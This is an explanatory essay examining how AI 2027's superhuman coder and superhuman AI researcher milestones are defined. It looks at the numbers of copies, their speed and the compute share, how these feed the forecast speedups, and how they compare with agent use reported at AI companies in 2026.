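# Copies, speed and compute share in the definitions of AI research milestones

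## What a milestone and its speedup mean

An AI research milestone is a defined level of AI ability at doing AI research. Forecasters use these milestones to estimate how fast AI could improve itself. One widely read set comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. The first two milestones are the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Roughly, an SC does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, and an SAR does all of the research as well as the best human researcher. Each milestone has a speedup, which is how many times as fast AI software would improve with these AIs at work as with human researchers alone. *AI 2027* forecasts a speedup of about 5 for SCs and about 25 for SARs.

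The idea behind these numbers is a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research help to build systems that are even better at it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of advance that could drive this loop. Hardware advances bring more and better chips, but they usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Software advances bring better algorithms, data and training methods, and a company can use the improved system for further research almost immediately.

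Some of this automation has already happened. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of its R&D work they did on their own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Neither percentage measures how much faster research goes, because a company can automate most of its coding and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. A forecast therefore needs a separate number for the speedup of the research as a whole.

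### How the takeoff forecast works

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates the time from the first SC to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. It uses a series of four milestones and makes two estimates for each step.

The first estimate is how long humans alone would need to reach the next milestone. In the estimate for going from SC to SAR, for instance, the company has an SC but may not use it to speed up research. The same number of human researchers continues with the same hardware, and no training run may use more computation than the one that produced the SC. The second estimate is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the work goes when the company uses its AI.

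Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier gives the calendar time. Lifland worked through an example, with figures from memory, on the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*: a step that would take humans three years, at a multiplier of 5, takes three-fifths of a year. The actual calculation is a little more elaborate, because the multiplier rises during each step from the value for the lower milestone to the value for the higher one. The published medians are these:

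| Milestone | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), vastly better than the best human researchers | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | – | 2,000 |

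The four human years between SC and SAR would take about ten months at a constant 5x speedup and about two months at a constant 25x. The simulated median is 0.3 years, or a bit under four months.

The result depends heavily on the speedup multipliers in the last column. The median human-only times add up to 118 years, but the median forecast for getting from SC to ASI is about one year. Halving every multiplier would double that time. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at the multipliers of 5 and 25 by combining their own estimates with small surveys of AI researchers, and they call the 5 "just a guess". In the scenario itself, OpenBrain's superhuman coder speeds up algorithmic progress by 4x, not 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who expected slower steps. They forecast 0.55 years from SC to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR, a step that took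 0.3 years in the simulation.

### What the progress multiplier measures

The definition compares two versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic progress and one that is not allowed to. Algorithmic progress means getting better at turning computing power into capable AI. If the company without AI needs N weeks to make the progress that the company with AI makes in one week, the multiplier is N. Early in the scenario, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would make in 1.5 weeks without AI, so its multiplier is 1.5.

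Compute stays nearly fixed in both versions. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest letting total computing power and the largest training run each grow by perhaps 1%, and only to try out improved algorithms. The company without AI may still use AI in what they call a "static role", for example to generate synthetic training data or as the subject of an experiment, but AI may not write its code or choose its experiments. For the human side of the comparison, they project the workforce from past growth, as if automation had never affected hiring. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing the people its AI had made redundant.

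The multiplier also covers the whole research process, including the hours researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. A large speedup in coding can therefore produce a much smaller progress multiplier.

The speedup is also a relative speed. AI Futures Project illustrates this with the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4. Suppose that cost has been halving every year under ordinary human research, and automation then brings a multiplier of 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but only briefly. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the automated company would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

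The forecasters missed this distinction in a companion forecast of when the first SC would arrive, where they treated a doubling of research speed as a doubling of the rate of software progress for as long as the AI stayed in use. This ignores that each further improvement is harder to find. Lifland described the mistake on AXRP and argued that it doesn't affect the takeoff calculation, because there the human-only time and the multiplier refer to the same stretch of research, with the same difficulty. That seems right, provided the human-only estimates account for diminishing returns. For the step from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for them only by intuition.

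AI Futures Project estimates that software progress, meaning better algorithms, accounts for about half of the current pace of AI progress, and growth in compute for the other half. Automated researchers speed up the software half but leave compute growth roughly unchanged. The scenario's software multiplier of 10 in June 2027 therefore makes AI progress overall about 5 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, the superhuman coder's 5x comes to about 3x overall (half of 5 plus half of 1).

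Other forecasts measure the overall pace directly. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot in which forecasters gave probabilities for a "3X acceleration" in the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms and data. A 3x progress multiplier is a weaker claim than a 3x acceleration in effective compute, because on the even split above, tripling software progress only doubles the overall pace. Some of the pilot's participants seem to have understood the terms in different ways despite being given a careful definition.

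### The superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher

The short definition of an SC is an AI that does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. The full definition in the takeoff forecast puts numbers on "faster" and "many". An AI system is an SC if all of the following hold:

- The company could run the whole AI workforce on 5% of its compute budget.
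- That workforce has 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers. An agent is one AI worker, and it may use several running instances of the model.
- The agents can do the coding tasks involved in AI research, such as implementing experiments. Coming up with experiments and deciding which to run first are outside the definition.
- On average, each agent finishes these tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's top coder would take. The measure is time to complete a task, whatever the speed at which the AI writes or "thinks".
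- The system has enough range to do the same for other top coders whose skills complement those of the first.

A superhuman coder (SC) may have more ability than its definition requires. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the first SC to have some research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They give a 15% chance that it will already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The first SC cannot arrive after the first SAR, because coding is part of AI research.

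The multiples of 30 apply to the human staff that the AI workforce has to match, with 30 copies of every coder and each copy working 30 times as fast. This is a much higher bar than replacing the staff a company actually has. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, at first thought the AI needed 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed just to keep up with an ordinary human staff, but Lifland corrected him.

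Under the April 2025 definition, an SAR does the work of the best human AI researcher, 30 times faster and with 30 times more agents, "as defined above in the superhuman coder milestone". It must also have enough range to do the same for other top researchers' work. The definition takes its speed and number of agents from the SC, so the 5% limit on compute probably applies too. The SIAR also has the 30x requirements. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe ASI only as roughly an SAR for every cognitive task.

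### Skill clauses and deployment clauses

These definitions combine two kinds of requirement. Skill clauses require an agent to match the best coder, or the best researcher, across the range of work that such people do. Three deployment clauses set how much of that skill the company can use: 30 times as many agents, 30 times greater speed and 5% of compute. If the work divided perfectly among the agents, the first two deployment clauses alone would give the company 900 times the coding output of a human staff made up entirely of copies of its top coder.

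The speed clause blurs the line between the two a little, because an agent can finish sooner by making fewer mistakes, which is a matter of skill, or by running on faster chips, which is not. Still, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the companion document on when the first SC would arrive, draws much the same line. It lists the gaps between an AI that has mastered a benchmark of research engineering tasks and an SC. Most of the gaps are about skill, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made tests, and an AI can cross those at the cost and speed of a human. A separate gap called "cost and speed" covers the move to 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast. Lifland's median for it was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 48; Jurkovic's was 6 months, and FutureSearch's was 13.5. On these estimates, a company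 could have an AI with all the listed coding skills and still need half a year or more of progress at that rate to reach an SC.

The two supplements define the SC slightly differently. The timelines forecast (Lifland and Jurkovic) requires 30 agents for each of the company's human "research engineers", while the takeoff forecast (Kokotajlo and Lifland) requires 30 for each of its human "researchers". If researchers is the wider group, the difference could be large. A company with 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are research engineers, would need 12,000 agents under the timelines definition and 30,000 under the takeoff definition. The 5x multiplier comes from the takeoff forecast, so it applies to the definition based on researchers.

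In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both forecasts with a single model. The progress multiplier became "AI software R&D uplift". The main coding milestone became the Automated Coder, which has to replace a company's coding staff but does not have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous. The SAR kept its name, but it now has to match the productivity of the company's best researchers, without 30 times their speed or number. The published 25x speedup therefore applies to the April 2025 SAR and not to the newer one, which has a weaker requirement.

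That change shows how far the deployment clauses can move while the skill stays almost the same. A company that reached the April 2025 milestones would, by definition, immediately have an enormous, very fast workforce of first-rate AI coders or researchers, running on a fairly small share of its compute. The 5x and 25x speedups are estimates of the combined effect. How much of each comes from the skill, and how much from the 30 times as many agents, the 30 times greater speed and the 5% of compute?

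## The number of copies

The takeoff forecast requires 30 times as many agents as human researchers. The number of AIs this implies depends on what counts as an agent and which human researchers to include.

One agent may use several instances of the model. In the simplest case, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain, the instances all try the same task at once and the agent uses the best attempt. They estimate that OpenBrain in 2027 could run 200,000 instances on 5% of its compute, and they treat these as equivalent to 50,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best humans. That is four instances per agent, so counting each instance as a worker at the full 30x speed would overstate the workforce fourfold.

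The 50,000 agents are about 30 times the number of researchers that Kokotajlo and Lifland project for OpenBrain in 2027, so the projected staff must be roughly 1,700. As with the progress multiplier, the projection leaves out any effect of automation on hiring. If automation led OpenBrain to employ only 850 researchers, a milestone of 30 agents per actual researcher would require 25,500 agents, so the company could reach it with half as many agents by hiring fewer people. With the projected staff as the baseline, the company needs 51,000 agents however many researchers it hires.

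Nobody can observe the projected staff, which is the number of people a company would have employed without AI, and it gets harder to estimate the longer AI influences hiring. Two analysts could therefore agree on how many agents a company runs and still disagree about whether it has reached the 30x threshold.

### Diminishing returns to parallel labour

Thirty times as many workers do less than 30 times as much work, partly because some steps have to wait for others. A researcher can't analyse an experiment before it finishes, or plan the follow-up before analysing it, however many colleagues help. Kokotajlo and Lifland illustrate this with the saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. A larger workforce also spends more of its time dividing up tasks, keeping everyone informed and fitting the results together.

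Workers also duplicate each other's work. If ten teams independently find the same improvement to a training method, the company has only one improvement. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) argues for these reasons that doubling research inputs need not double progress. It sketches three outcomes once AI has automated research: growth explodes if the limits on parallel work don't bind, explodes more slowly if they bind weakly, and doesn't explode if they bind strongly.

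Economists often describe diminishing returns of this kind with a power law:

output ∝ n^λ

Here n is the number of workers relative to the starting workforce, and λ (lambda) measures how well the work can be divided among them. If λ is 1, 30 times as many workers produce 30 times as much. If λ is 0, the extra workers add nothing. For values in between, each doubling of the workforce multiplies output by 2^λ, which is about 1.41 when λ is 0.5.

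Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that 30 times as much parallel labour would make research 3 times as fast, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. They don't state a λ, but their guess implies one of about 0.32, since 30^0.32 is about 3. The interval implies a λ between about 0.12 and 0.53. The later AI Futures Model from AI Futures Project uses a λ of about 0.5, so 30 times as many workers would produce about 5.5 times the output (the square root of 30). At that exponent, a company would need 900 times as many workers to get 30 times the output.

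Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, lowers the exponent λ as the workforce grows. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares hypothetical companies of different sizes, using a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. These exponents reflect Greenblatt's choice of company sizes, not measurements. Greenblatt chose the sizes so that a fivefold increase at the small end would matter about as much as a fiftyfold increase at the large end, and both raise output a little more than threefold. Greenblatt intends the 0.3 as a fairly severe allowance for the difficulty of using so many people.

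| Estimate | λ | Effect of 30 times as many workers |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | about 0.32 (implied) | 3x |
| AI Futures Model | about 0.5 | 5.5x |
| Greenblatt, smaller workforces | 0.7 | 10.8x |
| Greenblatt, larger workforces | 0.3 | 2.8x |

OpenBrain's expansion would span both of Greenblatt's ranges. Going from 1,700 workers to 4,000 at an exponent of 0.7 multiplies output by about 1.8, and going from 4,000 to 50,000 at 0.3 multiplies it by about 2.1. The combined increase is a little under 4x, not far from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess.

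An exponent that changes with size also seems more realistic than a single one. If λ were 0.4 throughout, 1,000 researchers would match 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which is plausible, but they would also match one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe.

The 3x and the 5.5x measure different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 3x is a speedup of all software research. They apply it after making every researcher 30 times as fast, which leaves the researchers very little experiment compute for each hour they work. The AI Futures Model applies its exponent to coding labour alone and brings in the limit on experiment compute afterwards. Getting 5.5 times as much useful coding labour could easily speed up research by 3x or less. So although the later model has a higher λ, it doesn't necessarily predict a larger benefit from extra copies.

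None of these numbers comes from watching AI agents do research in large groups. Kokotajlo and Lifland based theirs on brainstorming what the extra workers could do, and their interval ranges from a modest benefit to a large one.

### What the extra workers would do

The brainstorm assumes that experiment compute is the bottleneck. In that case the company can't give each new agent its own large experiment, and the agents have to help in other ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland list these:

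- Agents can watch experiments as they run, debate what the results mean, and stop a run as soon as starting the next one looks more valuable.
- They can put 30 times as much thought into the design of each experiment, checking for bugs and confounders and making sure that it tests the right hypothesis.
- They can analyse each result more thoroughly before anyone decides what to do next.
- They can pursue research that needs little compute, such as machine learning theory, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations of models' abilities.

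The same document gives more concrete examples in its discussion of superhuman coders. When it was written, even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies often ran overnight with nobody watching. With plenty of coders, a company could test every experiment, however small, for bugs in advance and have an agent fix some kinds of problems almost as soon as they occurred. It could also get more use out of the same chips, or write more complicated experiments that test several variables at once.

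AI researchers gave similar examples in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews. Abundant AI labour might remove subtle bugs, end experiments early and make every experiment as informative and efficient as today's best. But some of the researchers expected the effect to be small.

Some of these gains are probably limited. If bugs ruined a third of a company's experiments, catching every bug would increase the number of useful experiments by only 50%. Once a few agents have checked the code, another hundred would find little more. Monitoring has a similar limit, since it can save only the compute that a company now wastes on runs it should have stopped. Choosing better experiments has no such obvious limit, but it depends on research taste, and it isn't clear how far many agents can make up for taste that each of them lacks. Research that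 needs little compute can use many more workers, but it's unclear how much that research would speed up AI progress as a whole.

Companies had begun to use agents for some of this work by 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, describes notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had grown a lot since 2025, so the record may be due as much to extra chips as to extra labour.

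The agents' abilities were uneven too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. That fits the first item on Kokotajlo and Lifland's list quite well, since a company could benefit from many agents that watch experiments long before it had copies of its best coder.

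### Shared blind spots and better coordination

Another weakness of the copies in these forecasts is that they will tend to miss the same things. People do this less because they come from different backgrounds. If each reviewer overlooks one bug in ten, five reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would together miss only one in 100,000, while five with identical blind spots would still miss one in ten.

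Kokotajlo and Lifland include a penalty for the loss of diversity. For superhuman AI researchers, they "wildly guess" that it multiplies the speed of research by a factor of about 0.25 to 0.95. (The lower end is 0.25 in their table and 0.28 in their text.) The middle of that range is about 0.5, which would cut the 3x from extra copies to 1.5x. For superhuman coders, the penalty is much milder, at 0.8 to 1. Humans still choose the experiments at that milestone, and the AIs can ask them for a fresh look at the code.

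The milestone definitions require agents to be versatile enough to match other top coders or researchers with complementary skills. This addresses gaps in expertise, but even very versatile agents could still share a bad habit or a mistaken assumption.

The penalty for lost diversity comes from replacing people with copies, however many copies there are. A company that replaced each researcher with one AI would lose diversity too. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduce the penalty to distinguish a situation in which every researcher is as good as the best from one in which every researcher is a copy of the best. It therefore counts against the gain from higher skill as much as the gain from numbers. It matters most for the checking and debating they expect the extra copies to do, because that work is worth much less when everyone thinks alike.

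But AIs may coordinate better than people. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that AIs have "structural collective advantages relative to humans". For example, an agent could pass a colleague its complete working notes, where a human would write a short summary or call a meeting. Copies also keep the same quality as their number grows. A company that tried to hire 30 times as many people would soon run out of candidates as good as its current staff, so evidence from human companies may understate how useful extra copies would be. A company with thousands of agents would also have a strong incentive to reorganise its research to run more of it in parallel. Epoch AI treats the returns to that kind of investment as something a forecast has to estimate.

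These are good reasons to think that λ could be higher for AIs than for people, but they mostly concern coordination and hiring. An experiment that takes a week still takes a week however well the agents share their notes. Sharing notes doesn't necessarily prevent duplicated work either, because agents with the same training and the same notes may well come up with the same ideas. A company could restore some variety by using several different models, though this would probably mean less skilled work if one model is clearly the best. The size of each effect is unknown, so a range as wide as 0.25 to 0.95 is reasonable for the diversity penalty.

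### OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays

By late 2026 AI companies were already running agents in large numbers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites figures published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

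The 30,000 agents are more than half of the 50,000 in the forecast for OpenBrain. By number alone, Anthropic would have been most of the way to the superhuman coder milestone. But the milestone also requires each agent to match the best coder and to finish tasks in a thirtieth of the time, and the 30,000 agents did not have to meet any such standard.

OpenAI's 5.7 looks easier to compare with the 30x, because it is also a ratio of AI workers to human ones. Pistillo and colleagues took it from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November as a follow-up to the September report with the same main title. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains the unit. OpenAI divides the agents' total running time into eight-hour workdays, so 5.7 agent workdays are 45.6 hours of running time per researcher per day. In its September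 report, OpenAI gave 3.1 agent workdays for mid-August, and before June the agents' total running time was still below total human labour.

The ratio of 5.7 measures time, while the 30x in the superhuman coder definition counts workers. Agents can run day and night, so 45.6 hours spread over a full day averages about two agents running at any moment. The Rundown AI reports that over two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. Thirty agents running around the clock would log 720 hours a day, or 90 agent workdays, so on OpenAI's scale the figure to compare with 5.7 is about 90, before any allowance for speed or skill.

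OpenAI's count also seems to use smaller units. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the running time behind the earlier figure of 3.1 included subagents, which are agents launched by other agents to handle part of a task. Kokotajlo and Lifland would treat several instances working together on one task as a single agent. If an agent and its four subagents each run for an hour, OpenAI's method gives five hours, whereas the takeoff forecast might count the group as one worker for one hour.

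The two ratios also count humans differently. OpenAI compares the agents with its actual research organisation, and its September report uses "researcher" for anyone in that organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The 30x figure uses the staff that a company would have had without automation. If AI had led OpenAI to hire fewer people, the 5.7 figure would have been higher even with the same number of agents.

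Running time also doesn't measure how much useful work the agents finish, because an hour could go into a task that would take a person all day or into one that fails. The Rundown AI reports that, for delegated tasks that would take a human two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. Researchers changed which tasks they delegated over the same months, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

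Even if every hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, which is a generous assumption, the 5.7 would imply a speedup of much less than 5.7 times. Humans and agents together would supply 6.7 times as much labour as the humans alone, and with λ between 0.32 and 0.5 this would raise output by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.6. OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent use.

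## The speed of each copy

To have a superhuman coder, a company needs 30 times as many agents as researchers, and each agent must also be 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. An agent therefore has 16 minutes to do a job that takes that coder eight hours, and a little over five hours to do a month of full-time work (about 160 hours).

Speed here means how fast the AI completes work, not how fast it produces text. An AI that writes 100 times as fast as a person would still fall short of 30x if it threw away nine of every ten attempts. One that writes ten times as fast could reach 30x if the human coder spends two thirds of the time on mistakes that the AI doesn't make.

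Kokotajlo and Lifland also exclude time spent waiting for experiments and other "non-cognitive bottlenecks" when they measure how quickly an agent completes a task. If a researcher takes eight hours to write the code for a 12-hour training run, an agent that writes it in 16 minutes meets the 30x requirement. The run would still take 12 hours, so the whole job would shrink from 20 hours to a little over 12, which is only 1.6 times as fast.

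The definition requires this speed only "on average", which can be read in more than one way. If an agent does half of its tasks 59 times as fast as the best coder and the other half at the same speed, its average speed is 30x. But if all the tasks take the coder equally long, the agent finishes them all only about twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the 30x as tasks taking 30 times less time, which suggests the stricter reading, that the total time must fall to a thirtieth.

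AIs were well short of 30x when the forecast came out. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's data in early 2025 that AIs completed tasks roughly 5 times as fast as humans on average. Reaching 30x would take a sixfold gain, and the 30x is relative to a company's best coder, who is probably faster than most of the people METR timed.

### One fast worker or thirty slow ones

Thirty agents at human speed supply as many hours of work as one agent at 30 times human speed, but the fast agent finishes sooner when steps depend on one another. Suppose a project has 30 steps, each a day's work for a human, and no step can start until the previous one is complete. The 30 human-speed agents need 30 days, because only one can work at a time, while the fast agent needs one day. If the steps were independent, both would take a day.

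Much research coding has to be done in sequence. A programmer often can't see the second bug until fixing the first lets the program run that far, and the right design for one component depends on how the last one turned out. A single fast worker also doesn't have to brief anyone. One researcher in Forethought's interviews worried that extra engineers might just create more work for each other, for instance by having to review each other's code.

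The later AI Futures Project model uses a square-root rule, under which 100 times as many coders do only as much as the original coders working 10 times as fast. Kokotajlo wants to think more about serial speed, because the model assumes that experiment compute will be the bottleneck. If the need to do steps in order slows research more than a shortage of chips does, fast agents could be worth more than the model implies.

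### How AI 2027 turns instances into fast agents

A company can partly choose how fast its AIs run. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on computing power, works through this choice for a future model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, a chip has to read the parameters from its memory. A single reading can serve many copies of the model, which uses the hardware efficiently. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each copy's text so far, and with hundreds of copies, reading these records slows everything down.

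On 1,000 of the chips that Dean projects for 2027, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. Alternatively, it could divide each running model among ten chips and run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each fast copy would be 30 times as fast but would take the place of 440 slow ones, so the company would produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

The 200,000 instances that Kokotajlo and Lifland count as 50,000 agents at 30x fall between these extremes, at about 400 tokens per second each.

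The 30 seems to come from thinking speed. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which puts human thinking at ten words per second. By the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word, 400 tokens per second is about 300 words per second, or 30 times the human rate. The 200,000 copies in the AI Futures Project scenario also run "at 30x human thinking speed". Each instance therefore already thinks 30 times as fast as a person, and grouping the instances in fours does not change that speed.

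That calculation depends heavily on the figure for human thinking. Nobody can count the words in a person's thoughts, and many thoughts aren't in words. If the baseline is the speed of speech, about 2.5 words per second, 400 tokens per second would be 120 times human speed.

The conversion also assumes that thinking speed carries over to task speed, and that the extra instances make up for any inefficiency. An agent that thinks 30 times as fast as the best coder, but needs three times as many words to finish the same task, would be only 10 times as fast at that task. Tools also cause delays. At 30 times human speed, an agent could do an hour's worth of human thinking in the two minutes it spends waiting for a set of software tests. The exclusion of non-cognitive bottlenecks may keep such delays out of the official speed, but the company would still have to wait.

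The number of copies per agent is uncertain. According to a note in the scenario, each superhuman coder uses the equivalent of roughly eight copies on average. At that rate, 200,000 copies would make up 25,000 agents, half of the 50,000 in the scenario's main text. With a projected staff of about 1,700, OpenBrain would have about 15 agents per researcher, too few for the milestone.

### Less experiment compute for each hour of work

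The main limit on fast workers is that the company's chips don't speed up with them. Suppose a researcher has 100 chips for experiments, which supply 800 chip-hours over an eight-hour day. A researcher who is 30 times as fast does the same day's work in 16 minutes, during which the chips supply about 27 chip-hours. Each hour of the fast researcher's own time therefore comes with a thirtieth of the experiment compute. An experiment that runs for 12 hours overnight takes 360 hours of that researcher's own time, or 45 working days.

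This is a bigger problem for some kinds of research than for others. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already backlogged. Small experiments are less affected, because writing the code usually takes most of the time. One researcher thought fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) needed talented people more than chips.

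The interviewees also estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone with 30 copies of every employee at their company, each 30 times as fast. Four gave figures. One expected the project to go 50% faster, another 2 to 10 times as fast and a third 10 times as fast. The fourth thought that an eight-month project would have taken three or four weeks, with some chance that it would have taken only two to seven days. Apart from that last possibility, the estimates are all far below 30x, even with the extra copies.

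### The polls behind the 7x

To estimate the effect of speed alone, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that OpenBrain replaces each researcher and engineer with a digital copy that finishes tasks 30 times as fast, without adding workers or skill. They then use two informal polls of machine learning researchers about how compute affects their own progress.

A Twitter poll with 185 responses asked only about having ten times as much compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, towards the upper end. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it.

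Only the 0.6 figure directly concerns fast workers, who have less compute per hour, and it comes from just five answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland count these as six because one person gave separate figures for theory research (no slowdown) and empirical research (half the pace). The other answers ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Without the theory figure, the median would be 0.5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then lower the 0.6, guessing that a researcher at a leading company would keep 40% of the current pace with a tenth of the compute. They do so because the Slack respondents' work seemed to need less compute than the Twitter respondents' work, which may in turn need less than research at the leading companies.

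Even 40% may be too high. A researcher who loses nine tenths of their compute can run fewer experiments, but each one can still finish in the usual time. For a researcher who works 30 times as fast, every experiment takes 30 times as long relative to their own work, unless the company can speed it up by spreading it over more chips. Many experiments don't divide that well. Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* similarly warns that describing a company's researchers as 50 times as fast can make it seem to have "a serial compute advantage", as though its experiments had sped up too. The poll respondents were also answering for themselves, and a researcher who is short of compute can still learn from better-equipped colleagues, whereas everyone at OpenBrain would be short of compute.

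On the other hand, a company whose whole staff was this fast could reorganise its research around experiments that need little compute, and a single researcher answering a poll might not consider this possibility. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

### From 40% to a speedup

The guess of 40% is for a tenth of the compute, and the fast workers have a thirtieth. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that every tenfold cut leaves 40% of the previous pace. A thirtyfold cut is about 1.48 tenfold cuts, because log₁₀(30) ≈ 1.48, so the remaining pace should be

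0.4^1.48 ≈ 0.26

They give the same formula but the wrong result, 0.22. They multiply this by the 30x gain in speed to get 6.6, which they round to 7x. With the correct value, the speedup is about 7.8x. The error makes both this factor and their total for the superhuman AI researcher about a tenth too low.

The choice of 40% matters much more:

| Pace left with a tenth of the compute | Speedup from working 30 times as fast |
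|---|---|
| 20% (the lowest answer in the Slack poll) | 2.8x |
| 40% (Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess) | 7.8x |
| 50% (the Slack median without the theory answer) | 10.8x |
| 60% (the Slack median) | 14.1x |

Using the unadjusted Slack median would have made the factor nearly twice as large. By the most pessimistic respondent's estimate, making everyone 30 times as fast would have been worth less than 3x.

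Their assumption also implies a general rule. If everyone works s times as fast, the speedup is s × 0.4^(log₁₀ s). The second part equals s^(log₁₀ 0.4), and log₁₀ 0.4 is about −0.4, so the formula simplifies to

speedup ≈ s^0.6

Each doubling of the copies' speed makes research about 1.5 times as fast, and a tenfold increase makes it 4 times as fast. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6, nearly twice the 0.32 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about extra copies. By their estimates, the milestone's speed requirement makes research 7.8 times as fast, compared with 3 times for the required number of copies.

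The two exponents can be used to compare the options on Dean's hardware. If the company switched from 440,000 slow copies to 1,000 fast ones, the extra speed would multiply the pace by 7.8 and the loss of copies would divide it by about 7, so the options are nearly tied. Dean's guess, which he calls naive, is that the company would weigh speed and numbers about equally. But the comparison is only a rough check, because it applies an exponent based on a thirtyfold change in the number of copies to a 440-fold change.

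The rule may also be too generous to very fast workers. In the Slack poll, ten times as much compute added only 18% to the pace, while a tenfold cut took away 40%. Compute seems to matter more when there is less of it. If that pattern continues, another tenfold cut would slow the pace by a larger proportion than the first, and the exponent would fall as workers got faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland are unwilling to apply the poll data to a hundredfold cut, but they write that thirtyfold "feels like not too far".

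### Working around the clock

After making the 7x estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered that AIs don't need to sleep, eat or take weekends off. They say this arguably makes the agents 60 or 100 times as fast as top humans, instead of 30. An agent that is 30 times as fast and works all 168 hours of the week does 60 times as much as a person who works 84 hours, and about 100 times as much as one who works 50.

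Lifland would raise the factor from 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo would leave it at 7, because extra hours are less valuable than faster thinking and because the polls provide little evidence about such large cuts in compute per hour. The s^0.6 rule would give about 12x for workers who are 60 times as fast and 16x for those who are 100 times as fast, if it held that far. Lifland's 10 is therefore a fairly cautious adjustment.

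Kokotajlo seems right that the extra hours are worth less. The chips already run experiments at night, so agents that work through the night spread the same compute over more working hours. Night work also doesn't help with a task that already fits into one working day. At the superhuman coder milestone, humans still choose the experiments, so an agent that finishes at two in the morning may have to wait for someone to wake up. By June 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's best researchers are working in shifts around the clock to keep up.

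Kokotajlo and Lifland don't change their separate estimate based on Forethought's interviews. They say this is because the interviewers explicitly asked researchers to account for the lack of sleep. The interview script that Forethought published doesn't mention sleep, although the researchers' answers did cover the benefits of working without breaks. If some of the researchers were thinking only of the 30x, that estimate may need a small increase too.

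## The share of compute

A company with unlimited chips and one good enough agent could meet the requirement for copies by running the agent thousands of times. The superhuman coder definition rules this out by requiring the whole AI workforce to fit on 5% of the company's compute.

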